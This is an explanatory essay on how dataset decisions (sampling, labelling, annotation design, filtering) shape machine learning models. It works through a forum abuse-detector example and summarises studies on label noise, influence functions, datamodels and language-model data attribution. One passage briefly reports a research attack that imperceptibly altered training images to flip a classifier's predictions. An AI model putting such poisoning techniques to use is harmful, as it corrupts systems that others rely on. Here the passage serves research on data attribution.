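# How dataset decisions shape machine learning models, and the case for a dataset development lifecycle

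## What a training dataset is and where its makers decide

Machine learning produces software from examples instead of hand-written rules. To separate spam from ordinary mail, a programmer can write out the conditions for spam, or can collect several thousand messages, label each as spam or not, and let an algorithm search for a formula that reproduces the labels. The collection of labeled messages is the training dataset, and the formula is the model. People choose which examples go into the dataset, what answer each one gets and what to throw away. Researchers have studied in several ways how much those choices shape the model, compared with the choice of algorithm or the amount of computing power. Some of them have concluded that datasets need the kind of staged, documented development that other software gets.

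### Fitting a model to examples

A hypothetical discussion forum gets more comments than its few moderators can read. Its owners want software that flags abusive comments for a moderator to review. Each example in their training dataset pairs a comment's text with a label, 1 for abusive and 0 for not abusive. The people who assign the labels are called annotators.

The model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given a comment, it returns a probability p that the comment is abusive. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the probabilities are too. The training algorithm compares each probability with the label and computes a penalty, commonly −ln p where the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) where the label is 0. For a comment with label 1, the penalty is 1.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and only 0.11 at 0.9. The algorithm shifts the weights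 slightly to lower the average penalty over the dataset, then repeats this a very large number of times. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of correction, mistake by mistake, in the largest current systems.

This loop uses only the comments in the dataset and the labels annotators gave them, with no separate definition of abuse. If the annotators labeled every comment containing a swear word 1 and every other comment 0, a model that detected swearing would fit the data perfectly.

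To find out whether a model works on comments outside its training data, developers hold back some labelled examples as a test set. These examples usually come from the same collection as the training data, and the same people label them under the same instructions. A good test score therefore shows that the model has learned to reproduce the labels, whether or not the labels are any good, so the swearing detector would score very well.

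In pretraining, their first and largest training stage, language models learn to predict text, so the text itself supplies the answers and nobody has to label it. Developers instead decide which text to use. They write filters, which are rules or classifiers for selecting which documents to keep, remove duplicates, and set the proportions of different sources. The full specification is called a data recipe. Human judgements come back in during post-training, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant using example answers, people's preferences between answers, or rewards for correct answers.

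### The forum's dataset, from purpose to release

The forum's owners face a series of decisions before training starts, and many people have faced them before. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) reviewed 63 public datasets for training abuse detectors and recorded what their makers did.

The first decision is the dataset's purpose. The owners want a queue for moderators, where some false alarms are acceptable. Automatic deletion would need a stricter standard, and detecting illegal speech would need different comments, since platforms have usually removed most of the illegal material before researchers collect a sample.

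Someone then has to define abuse. *Abusive Language Detection in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) chose one definition among several in the literature: an expression that aims to hurt or attack people because of race, appearance, gender identity, religion, ethnicity or nationality. On the forum, that definition would not cover "you're too stupid to post here" or, on a strict reading, a sneer at somebody's disability. It also depends on intent, which annotators can't see. Some comments in that dataset used abusive language to defend the victims of other abuse, and annotators need a rule for those too. The owners could split the label into insults, threats and group hatred, but finer categories only help if each contains enough examples and annotators can tell them apart.

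Choosing which comments to label is difficult because abuse is rare. Vidgen and Derczynski put its prevalence outside datasets at probably less than 1%, so a random 10,000 comments would contain fewer than 100 abusive ones, which gives a model few examples to learn from. Many dataset makers instead search for particular keywords, communities or users, and abuse makes up 36.7% of the content in the average dataset of the 63. Suppose the forum's model catches 90% of abusive comments and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test set with 36.7% abuse, about 91% of its flags are correct. On the live forum, with 1% abuse, only about 15% of the same model's flags are correct, because a much larger share of the comments are harmless.

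The way makers search for data also affects what a dataset contains. In one much-cited collection of racist and sexist tweets, two accounts wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A model could score well on this dataset by learning to recognize the writing styles of three people.

Dataset makers also decide who labels the data. Experts or trained annotators labeled 28 of the 63 datasets, and crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online, labeled 21. "Expert" could mean anyone from an undergraduate with a little training to a researcher with a doctorate in the study of prejudice. One team used annotators in Venezuela to label posts in English. For 27 of the datasets, the makers gave no information about the annotators.

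Instead of using annotators, the owners could label a comment abusive if their moderators had deleted it. Deletion would then be a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one the model is meant to predict. But moderators also delete spam and pornography, so the model would learn to flag those too.

If the owners hire annotators, they need an annotation instrument, which consists of the screens, questions, definitions and order of tasks used to collect labels. One team in the review asked annotators whether, in their opinion, a tweet contained hate speech. Another told annotators to distinguish hateful language from language that was only offensive. Only three of the 63 datasets appear to have come from annotators who saw the whole conversation, although context can change what a message means. For example, "nice one, genius" can be praise after a good joke or an insult after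 somebody admits to a mistake.

Suppose three annotators see that comment and two call it abusive. The owners can go with the majority (two-thirds agreement is the most common threshold in the field), ask a fourth person, record the label as 0.67, or drop the comment. Under the penalty above, a majority label moves the model's probability towards 1, a fractional label moves it towards 0.67, and a dropped comment has no effect. Vidgen and Derczynski don't regard low agreement as necessarily a fault, because in their view annotators construct a judgement about abuse together rather than discover a true label.

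Preprocessing, which is everything the owners do to the comments before training, removes more of them. A team that leaves out deleted comments to tidy the dataset also loses many ironic ones, which are hard for annotators and models. Irony appeared in 33.9% of deleted comments in a Croatian dataset and 18.1% in a Slovene one.

The way a dataset is published can also change its contents. Some researchers release only labels and post identifiers, so others must download the text again. By one estimate, a dataset released this way lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months. Abusive posts tend to disappear faster than harmless ones, and blatant abuse probably disappears faster than subtle abuse. Later teams may therefore train on a milder dataset under the same name.

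A forum's labels can also be used in ways its owners don't expect. Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, began as a tool for scoring comments on websites. By 2023, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to measure offensive output from their language models and to cut harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). People's judgments about rude comments had thus become part of a filter for training data. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and users of the forum software Discourse have been discussing general language models as a replacement. A forum that switches will use a model whose training data other people have already chosen. Its owners won't have to train the model, but they will still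 have to define abuse in a prompt and will need labelled comments to check whether the model works.

### Why researchers held the data fixed

For most of machine learning's history, researchers kept the data fixed and worked on the algorithms, because sharing a dataset let them compare methods. Around 1960, laboratories working on handwriting recognition each tested their methods on their own samples, so nobody could tell whose was better. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, got 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then tried other people's methods on the resulting 1,800 characters. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% was only 19.6% accurate on them. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage, but warned that the data made an "unintended, incomplete" standard.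 Another researcher, Bledsoe, trained on characters from 40 of the writers and tested on those from the other ten, which was probably the first documented split into training and test data.

Sharing datasets then became established practice. In 1986 the US defence research agency DARPA resumed funding AI on the basis of common datasets and outside scoring. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student, started the UCI repository, which let researchers download datasets and compare results. Hardt and Recht, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), credit the reuse of datasets split into training and test sets as benchmarks with transforming machine learning.

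A later experiment shows why sharing the same dataset worked. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a team under Benjamin Recht built a new test set for it by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report in their textbook chapter *Datasets* that every model did worse on the new set, by about five years' worth of progress, but the models that did better on the old set also did better on the new one. If each laboratory had collected its own photographs, the differences between collections would have been much larger than the differences between algorithms. The result supports keeping the data the same across laboratories. It is also fairly strong evidence that data decisions matter, because the scores changed that much even when a team carefully tried to repeat the original decisions.

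Once a dataset became a benchmark, few people had reason to ask how it was made. TIMIT, a speech dataset from the DARPA programme, contains 630 speakers, of whom 70% are men and 578 are white. Most worked for Texas Instruments. The standard ImageNet benchmark has 1,000 categories, and 118 of them are dog breeds, though it isn't entirely clear why. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021), which proposes a staged lifecycle for dataset development, describes a vicious circle in which researchers give little credit for data work, so they document it poorly, which lowers its standing further. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch and colleagues) found that research concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets between 2015 and 2020.

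The reaction became known as "data-centric AI". A Stanford group was already promoting training data as "the new new oil" around 2016, according to Hazy Research's *The Road to Software 2.0 or Data‑Centric AI*. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain laboratory, made it a public campaign in 2021. In *Data-Centric AI Development, Part 2*, Ng argued that benchmark research holds the data fixed and improves the code, but that for many practical applications teams would do better to improve the data, especially when they have fewer than 10,000 examples. The problems Ng described were mundane, such as transcribers punctuating the same "um" in different ways. When Ng asked an audience of manufacturers how much data they used, most said 50 images or fewer, according to Hou (2021), in *This A.I. entrepreneur is working to bring machine learning to more industries*. In a dataset of 50 images, one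 careless label affects 2% of the training examples.

Ng's main example, from a 2021 talk, was a system that detected defects in sheet steel with 76% accuracy when the plant wanted 90%. Work on the model added nothing, while work on the data added 16.9 percentage points, according to 1Cademy's *Comparison of Improvements to Code and to Data* (2021), a second-hand note of Ng's results. The results come from one factory, and Ng founded Landing AI, a company that sells this approach. If engineers had already tuned the model, more tuning would also have had little left to improve. The Stanford group cautioned in *What Data‑Centric AI is Not* that the importance of data was not a new idea, and that techniques for working with it go back decades.

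### How strong a claim

People who say that "the data makes the model" can mean at least three things. The modest version is that data decisions change models, so labeling the forum's comments differently produces a different detector. We would expect this from how training works, and the more interesting questions are how large the changes are and where they show up.

Ng claims that data decisions often matter more than other design choices. Testing this requires a comparison, which can easily be unfair by accident, for example if researchers relabel an entire dataset but adjust only one setting of the algorithm. The answer may also differ between a factory with 50 photographs and a laboratory with trillions of words.

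The boldest version of the claim is that data determine behaviour. In *The “it” in AI models is the dataset*, James Betker (2023) describes being struck by how alike the results were after almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a personal blog, Betker concludes that model behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". The claim applies only to models with enough weights and enough training time, and it rests on Betker's experience, not on a published experiment. It is also the easiest of the three to weaken, because two sufficiently large, fully trained models that behaved differently despite sharing a dataset would be evidence against it.

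The evidence in the following sections needs to be judged separately for each version, because showing that new labels change a detector does not show that labels alone determine what it does. Learning theory can prove what must happen under stated assumptions, such as that training and test examples come from the same source, but real datasets often violate those assumptions. Controlled training experiments are the best tool for establishing cause and effect. In these, researchers train models that differ in only one respect, here usually a decision about the data. The results are established only for the models and datasets tested, and they bear on Ng's version only if the researchers also vary something other than the data. Audits examine systems that people actually use, so they can find failures that occur in practice and at scale, but outside auditors can seldom retrain the system and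 have to infer that the data caused the failures. Interviews and document studies give the closest view of the decisions themselves, including "data cascades", in which an early shortcut causes trouble much later, but they record only what practitioners believe about causes.

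## What learning theory predicts

The training loop in the forum example has a standard mathematical form, empirical risk minimisation. Let zᵢ stand for one training example, made up of a comment xᵢ and its label yᵢ. Let θ stand for the model's weights, and L(zᵢ, θ) for the penalty that a model with those weights gets on that example. Training searches for the weights with the lowest average penalty over all n examples:

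θ̂ = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ)

The average on the right is the empirical risk. The forum's owners would rather minimise the average penalty on next year's comments, but nobody can compute that, so they minimise the average over the dataset instead.

Dataset makers choose both parts of every example, the comment and its label. The mix of comments determines how much each kind counts in the average, so if a third of the dataset is sarcasm, sarcasm gets a third of the weight. The labels define the right answers. Dataset makers don't control the penalty L or the range of models that θ can describe, and both can change how much a data decision matters. In large networks, the formula also doesn't determine a single setting of the weights, because many different settings fit the same dataset about equally well (underspecification).

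### A skewed sample

Suppose the forum's owners want to predict how many minutes a moderator will need to review an appeal against a ban. Appeals in English take 10 minutes on average and appeals in other languages take 20. A very crude model gives one number, c, for every appeal, and its penalty is the squared error. If 90% of the sample is in English, the average penalty is

0.9(c − 10)² + 0.1(c − 20)²

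plus a constant for the spread within each group. The slope of this expression is 2c − 22, which is zero at c = 11. With a 50/50 sample the slope is 2c − 30, and the model predicts 15.

Whether 11 or 15 minutes is the better prediction depends on the mix of real appeals. If 90% are in English, predicting 11 gives an average squared error of 9, ignoring the spread within groups, and predicting 15 gives 25. If half are in English, predicting 11 gives 41 and predicting 15 still gives 25. A sample is therefore skewed only relative to the cases the model will meet, or to the cases its owners care about. The owners might reasonably prefer 15 even on the mostly English forum, because a prediction of 11 is off by 9 minutes for everyone in the smaller group.

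If the model is also given the language of the appeal, it can predict a for English and b for the rest. The average penalty becomes 0.9(a − 10)² + 0.1(b − 20)². Each term reaches its minimum separately, at a = 10 and b = 20, so the weights 0.9 and 0.1 don't affect the predictions. The change to the sample that moves the crude model's prediction by four minutes therefore leaves this model's predictions unchanged. The effect of the sample also depends on the penalty. If every appeal took exactly its group's average time and the crude model used absolute instead of squared error, the 90/10 sample would give a prediction of 10, the same as a sample without the smaller group.

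Real models fall between these two. They can tell some groups apart and must learn about each from a limited number of examples. In a sample of 1,000 appeals split 90/10 between two groups, the smaller group's average is based on 100 cases. If values vary equally within both groups, that average has three times the random error of the larger group's average.

An input that identifies a group doesn't help when selection within that group depends on the outcome being predicted. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, created an example using the records of 20,000 diabetic patients and a model that predicted hospital readmission within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not, which raised the readmission rate among children from 12.5% to 75%. The model had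 an input that identified children, and it misclassified many children in the test set. Without that input, it would have had much less opportunity to learn the false rate.

### Wrong labels

For comments that look alike to the model, let η be the true probability that a comment is abusive and q the share that annotators label 1. The penalty from the forum example, averaged over these comments, is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. Given enough data and enough weights, the model's output therefore approaches q, so it approaches the true probability only where q equals η.

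Suppose annotators miss 30% of abusive comments and never flag a harmless one. A comment with probability η of being abusive then has probability q = 0.7η of being labeled abusive. A classifier that learns q and flags comments when its output exceeds 0.5 will flag only those with η > 0.714. It lets through every comment with η between 0.5 and 0.714, although each is more likely abusive than not. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues studied this situation, in which the chance of a flipped label depends on the true class, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*.

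Errors that go both ways at the same rate behave quite differently. If annotators flip every label with probability ρ, then

q = (1 − ρ)η + ρ(1 − η), and so q − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½).

For any ρ below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, so q is above one half exactly when η is. The ideal boundary therefore does not move, even at ρ = 0.4. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves that, for any number of classes, the ideal classifier for the noisy labels is also ideal for the clean ones if and only if the noise does not change which class is most likely. An annotation team that flips 40% of labels at random thus does less damage to the ideal classifier than a team that labels every harmless comment correctly but misses 30% of the abusive ones.

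Random flips still increase the number of examples a model needs. At ρ = 0.3, a comment with η = 0.9 gets a score of 0.66, and every distance from the threshold shrinks to 0.4 of its former size, which makes it harder to learn which side a comment is on. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls this ratio the relative signal strength, κ. In its bounds, the random part of the error is proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n), so a κ of 0.4 requires about 6.25 times as many examples to reach the same random error.

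One-sided errors are easy to correct if their rate is known. If annotators miss 30% of abuse, the owners can recover the correct boundary by lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35. A moderator's queue sorted by score needs no correction, since multiplying every probability by 0.7 doesn't change the order. Natarajan and colleagues give a more general correction, which changes the penalty so that its expected value under the noisy labels equals the one under the true labels. All of this assumes that annotators miss every kind of abusive comment equally often. If they miss 10% of blatant insults and 60% of ironic ones, the probability that an ironic comment is labelled abusive is at most 0.4, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 never flags even clearly abusive irony. In the sorted queue, an ironic comment that is certainly abusive can also rank below a doubtful insult.

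### Why more data of the same kind does not help

The random error in an average shrinks as the sample grows, but the sampling and labelling determine the value it converges to. With a million appeals drawn 90/10, the crude model's prediction would be very close to 11. When annotators make errors, more data can even make predictions worse. For example, if comments have η = 0.6 and annotators miss 30% of abuse, then q = 0.42. With 100 such comments, there is about a 5% chance that more than half are labelled 1, in which case the model gets them right by luck. With 10,000 comments, that chance is practically zero.

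Zhu and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for label errors in general. Let ε be the largest share of cases in which the labels carry little or no signal, including those where the wrong answer is the most common label, and let K be the number of classes. Then, for every training method that sees only the noisy labels, some problem fitting that description exists on which the expected error exceeds that of the best possible classifier by at least

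((K − 1)/K) ε + a term proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n).

The second term falls as n grows, but the first does not depend on n. If annotators reliably mislabel 4% of the forum's comments, no method can guarantee coming within two percentage points of the best classifier, even with unlimited data. This is a worst-case result, and it applies only to methods without outside information, such as a few hundred carefully checked labels or a known error rate. Surprisingly, it also implies that ordinary training, which treats the labels as correct, comes close to the best guarantee available. Zhu and colleagues tried ordinary training on photographs labeled by fallible human annotators. They fitted a simple classifier to features that another network had learned without labels, and got the best results then known on that benchmark.

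The argument also applies to proxy labels. If a hospital's spending records stand in for illness, more records give a better estimate of spending, but not necessarily of illness.

### Influence functions

These derivations describe whole groups of examples, but dataset makers often want to know what a particular prediction would have been without particular examples. They could delete the examples and train again, but this is far too slow to do for each of thousands of examples. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics into machine learning, use a single trained model to estimate the answer.

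At the minimum of the empirical risk, the pulls of all the training examples on the weights cancel out. Reduce the weight of one example z by a small amount, and the remaining pulls no longer balance, so the weights move until they do. How far they move depends on how sharply the average penalty curves. Removing z altogether means reducing its weight by 1/n, which changes the penalty on a test case by approximately

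(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here ∇L(z, θ̂) is the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the penalty on z fastest, and ∇L(z_test, θ̂) is the same for the test case. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average penalty, which measures how strongly the rest of the data resists a change in the weights.

The crude appeals model provides a simple check of the formula. Suppose there are 100 appeals, 90 that took exactly 10 minutes and 10 that took exactly 20, so c = 11. For a 20-minute appeal, the gradient is 2(11 − 20) = −18 and the second derivative is 2. The estimated effect of removing one such appeal is −18/(2 × 100) = −0.09, which gives a prediction of 10.91. Retraining without it gives 1,080/99, which rounds to the same value. Removing a 10-minute appeal moves the prediction by only 0.01, so each example from the small group has nine times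 the influence. Adding up the estimates for all ten 20-minute appeals gives a prediction of 10.1, but the true answer is 10, because the formula is a straight-line approximation that becomes less accurate as the change gets bigger.

Koh and Liang assume that the penalty has second derivatives, that the empirical risk is strictly convex (a bowl with one lowest point), and that training has reached that point. The method works well when these assumptions hold or nearly hold. In the hospital example, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential on a misclassified child as the next most influential patients. Reading the model's weights would not have exposed them, since 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the input for being a child. Koh and Liang also used influence to attack a dataset for a classifier of dogs and fish, in which they trained only the final layer. For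 each test image the model had classified correctly, they altered one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for the eye to notice, and this flipped the prediction for 57% of those test images.

Neural networks break the assumptions because their risk has many low points, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between estimated and actual effects in a network with about 2,600 weights, which encouraged people to use the method on much larger ones. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that the correlation depended on the network's size and how it was trained. On a tiny dataset of iris flowers, the rank correlation with retraining was 0.97 when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 when it didn't. Widening the network from 8 units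 to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and it was also lower in deeper networks.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, found the main reason influence estimates fail to predict retraining. For five networks that read handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining from scratch lay between −0.08 and 0.12, which made the estimates useless as predictions. But they correlated at 0.52 to 0.99 with the result of starting from the finished network and raising the penalty on one example, while holding the weights and the other predictions close to where they were. The formula describes this kind of small change to a finished model, whereas retraining from scratch can take a network whose loss has many low points to a different one. Bae and colleagues point out that the estimates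 are good enough for some jobs, such as finding mislabelled examples. However, a dataset maker can't use them to predict what model a different dataset would have produced.

### Datamodels

With enough computing power, one can skip the calculus and retrain. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, each time using a random half of the photographs. Each network took 17 seconds, or about two months in all on a single processor. For each test photograph they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then fitted a linear formula:

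predicted margin = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ · [1 if training photograph i was in the half, otherwise 0]

The formula is the datamodel for that test photograph, and θᵢ estimates how much training photograph i helps or hurts. Although this simple sum of 50,000 separate effects uses no information about the content of the photographs or about the network, its predictions on new random halves correlated at more than 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over 100 networks per half. It also worked well for deletions unlike those used to fit it, such as removing the most helpful photographs together.

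Predictions depended on surprisingly few examples. For about half of the test photographs, removing some 200 chosen training photographs, or 0.4% of the dataset, was enough to make networks get the answer wrong on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Ilyas and colleagues confirmed most of these removal results by retraining without the chosen photographs. Mislabelling has a stronger effect than removal, and mislabelling 35 chosen photographs was enough for half of the test set. This is as one would expect, because the penalty pulls the model towards a wrong label, whereas removing an example only stops its pull.

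This strongly supports the modest claim that data decisions change models, but each set of 200 examples was picked to flip one particular prediction, and a random 200 would have almost no effect. Ordinary dataset decisions fall in between. A filter that drops one dialect or one website removes many similar examples at once, which is closer to a chosen set than to a random one. Datamodels describe the average over many training runs, because two networks trained on the same photographs can disagree on a given image. The approach needs hundreds of thousands of complete training runs, which rules it out for a large language model.

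### Tracing language models back to their data

Developers want to know which training documents are responsible for a language model's skills, factual errors and unwanted behaviors. Data attribution methods try to identify those documents. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes two ways to test these methods. One checks whether a method predicts what happens when researchers retrain on random subsets of the data. The other checks whether it ranks known supporting examples first.

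The biggest advance on retraining was *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025). MAGIC works backwards through every step of the training run to compute exactly how the final prediction responds to a tiny change in each example's weight, rather than approximating the effect from the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, so that they could predict what this specific model would have done with different examples. When they removed random 1% subsets of the data used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, the predicted and actual test losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. Earlier methods did no better than guessing. Accuracy falls when more data is removed, because MAGIC also extrapolates linearly from the original dataset. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), a follow-up, explains that the calculation takes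 three to five times as much computation as training the model and must be repeated for each prediction, although each result covers all possible subsets.

Pretraining has proved harder than fine-tuning, which is a short final stage. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic, then applied MAGIC to a run of 30,518 steps. The quantity that MAGIC carries backwards grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, which compounded to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth kept the scores finite, but they barely predicted the results of retraining, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. Over windows of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were 0.86 to 0.99.

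Even in the short windows, the ranking of individual blocks of text held only for the run that produced it. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser, the new ranking of the same blocks had a correlation of at most 0.09 with the old one. Results for whole families of data did carry over between runs. After the researchers deleted all the worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they deleted the same amount of data at random. It solved 126 after they deleted arithmetic facts and 139 after they deleted code traces. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so some of their effect may come from teaching the format. Still, the pattern is encouraging for dataset makers, who mostly decide about kinds of data and rarely about single documents. The unstable rankings count somewhat against the view that the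 dataset determines everything, at least at the level of individual examples.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training examples that attribution methods rank highest contain what the model learned. They removed every sentence they could find with a given grammatical feature, trained a second model without those sentences, and kept the test items that only the first model got right. The removed sentences were then the likely source of the skill, so a good attribution method should rank them at the top. For sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples had the feature. For reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", the best figure was 30%, while plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. Many of the apparent misses were loosely relevant, as "The boy hurt his knee" might be for the reflexive.

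Facts were harder. In models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France, and 66% mentioned just one. This may be partly because the fact isn't stored in any particular set of sentences. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves, along with many that mentioned one, the model's accuracy on facts with good support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could often pick the right answer from other cues, such as one city being a more likely answer than the rest. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* likewise finds that redundancy lowers the performance of attribution methods. If ten documents support the same answer, removing any one changes very little, so a method that estimates the effect of single removals has almost nothing to detect.

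The scores may also fail to predict the effect of changing a dataset. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data for language models. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, argue that removing a document, changing its weight and changing the whole mixture are separate interventions, and that an estimate for one is no evidence about the others. They add that a document's past contribution is a poor guide to its future value, since a model may have already learned all it can from it.

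Their main example is an attempt by Coalson and colleagues (2025) to make a small language model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the most influence on toxic output cut toxicity by 10% at most. Dropping half of all documents cut it by a third, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. The document scores had combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and of odd words in harmless text. After Coalson and colleagues separated these and penalised only the 2% of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the toxic passages, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Tokens chosen with a model of 160 million weights also worked for one with a billion. But both models were trained on the same text, so it is unknown whether the rule for choosing tokens would work on a new dataset. It is also unknown whether a toxicity classifier that needs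 little compute would have done as well.

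## Experiments that change the labelling or selection of examples

Attribution methods estimate the effect of training on a different dataset, but researchers can also build that dataset, train on it and compare the results. They need to distinguish relabelling the training examples, which changes the model, from relabelling the test examples, which changes only its score. If the forum's owners decide that friendly swearing is harmless and relabel only their test set, their swearing detector's score drops even though it flags the same comments as before. A team that rewrites its annotation instructions before splitting its data usually changes both the model and the test, so it can't tell from the score which change caused the difference.

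### Five layouts for the same two questions

Survey researchers have known for decades that the wording and order of questions change people's answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television than when asked whether it should "allow" them. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such effects carry over to models trained on the answers. They chose 3,000 tweets from an existing collection, including some that earlier annotators had agreed about and some they had disagreed about. To relabel the tweets, they recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdwork platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of an annotation instrument.

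The five versions differed only in layout and order. All used the same tutorial and the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and all allowed a tweet to count as both. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and every tweet had three annotators in each version.

| Version | What annotators did | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Answered both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
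| B | Hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Version D produced a quarter more hate-speech labels than version A from the same tweets. Kern and colleagues offer several explanations but can't separate their effects. Annotators who see both options on one screen may tick only the first that fits, or they may distinguish the two categories more sharply because they see them side by side. In versions D and E, annotators may have been tired or bored by the second round, and each question did get fewer positive answers when it came second.

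Kern and colleagues then trained a separate model on each version's labels for 2,250 of the tweets and kept the other 750 for testing. The model was BERT, an older Google language model that researchers often adapt for classification. They measured agreement between the models' predictions with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and averaged the results over ten training runs. Pairs of models trained on different versions agreed at 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech and 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language.

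These figures would fall short of 1 even if layout had no effect, because a second group of annotators using identical screens would also have given somewhat different labels. The experiment had no such group, but the offensive-language results contain a rough substitute. The models from versions B to E agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, although different people had labelled each version. The model from version A agreed with those four at only 0.68 to 0.75. This suggests that putting both questions on one screen changed the model, although the hate-speech results have no comparable pattern. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is also the most common in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks.

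The models agreed with each other more than the annotators did. When Kern and colleagues compared the most common hate-speech label for each tweet across versions, agreement was only 0.48 to 0.60. The higher agreement between models is roughly what one would expect if much of the annotators' disagreement was random, since randomly flipped labels make a boundary harder to learn without moving it.

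Differences in accuracy were small. On test labels pooled from all five versions, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative examples) ranged from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech and from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language. Models also did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, as they should have if each layout had led to a model learning a distinct idea of hate speech. On a measure of how well a model ranks offensive tweets above the rest, scores varied more with the version used for testing than with the version used for training. If a developer redesigned the screens and the score changed, the change might therefore come mostly from the test labels.

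### Asking about facts or about rules

The five layouts all used the same questions, but *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) varied the question. One of its four settings was a discussion forum whose rule banned comments that were negative about race, religion or other sensitive characteristics, threatened anyone, or used obscene language. One group of annotators never saw the rule and only reported whether each of the three features was present. A comment counted as a violation if the annotator ticked any of them. Another group read the rule and answered whether the comment broke it. The other settings were a dress code, a school meal policy and an apartment building's rules about dogs. Each setting had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled each item under each condition.

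People asked about facts produced more violation labels in all four settings, although both routes should logically lead to the same label. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs.

Some of this gap could come from errors adding up across features. An annotator who has a 5% chance of wrongly ticking each of three features has a 14% chance of ticking at least one. But the people who judged the rule also had to say which features justified their answer, and they reported 11 of the 12 features less often than the people asked only about facts. Balagopalan and colleagues also told a third group what the facts were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office, and the gap remained. They interpret this as people giving the benefit of the doubt when a "yes" means that somebody has broken a rule, since a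 wrong verdict might hurt someone in a way that a purely factual mistake would not.

The researchers trained classifiers on each kind of label and tested all of them on people's judgements about the rule. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often flagged items that people considered acceptable. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or from discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On the forum comments, switching a small language model from factual labels to rule judgements improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from keeping the factual labels and switching to a larger model.

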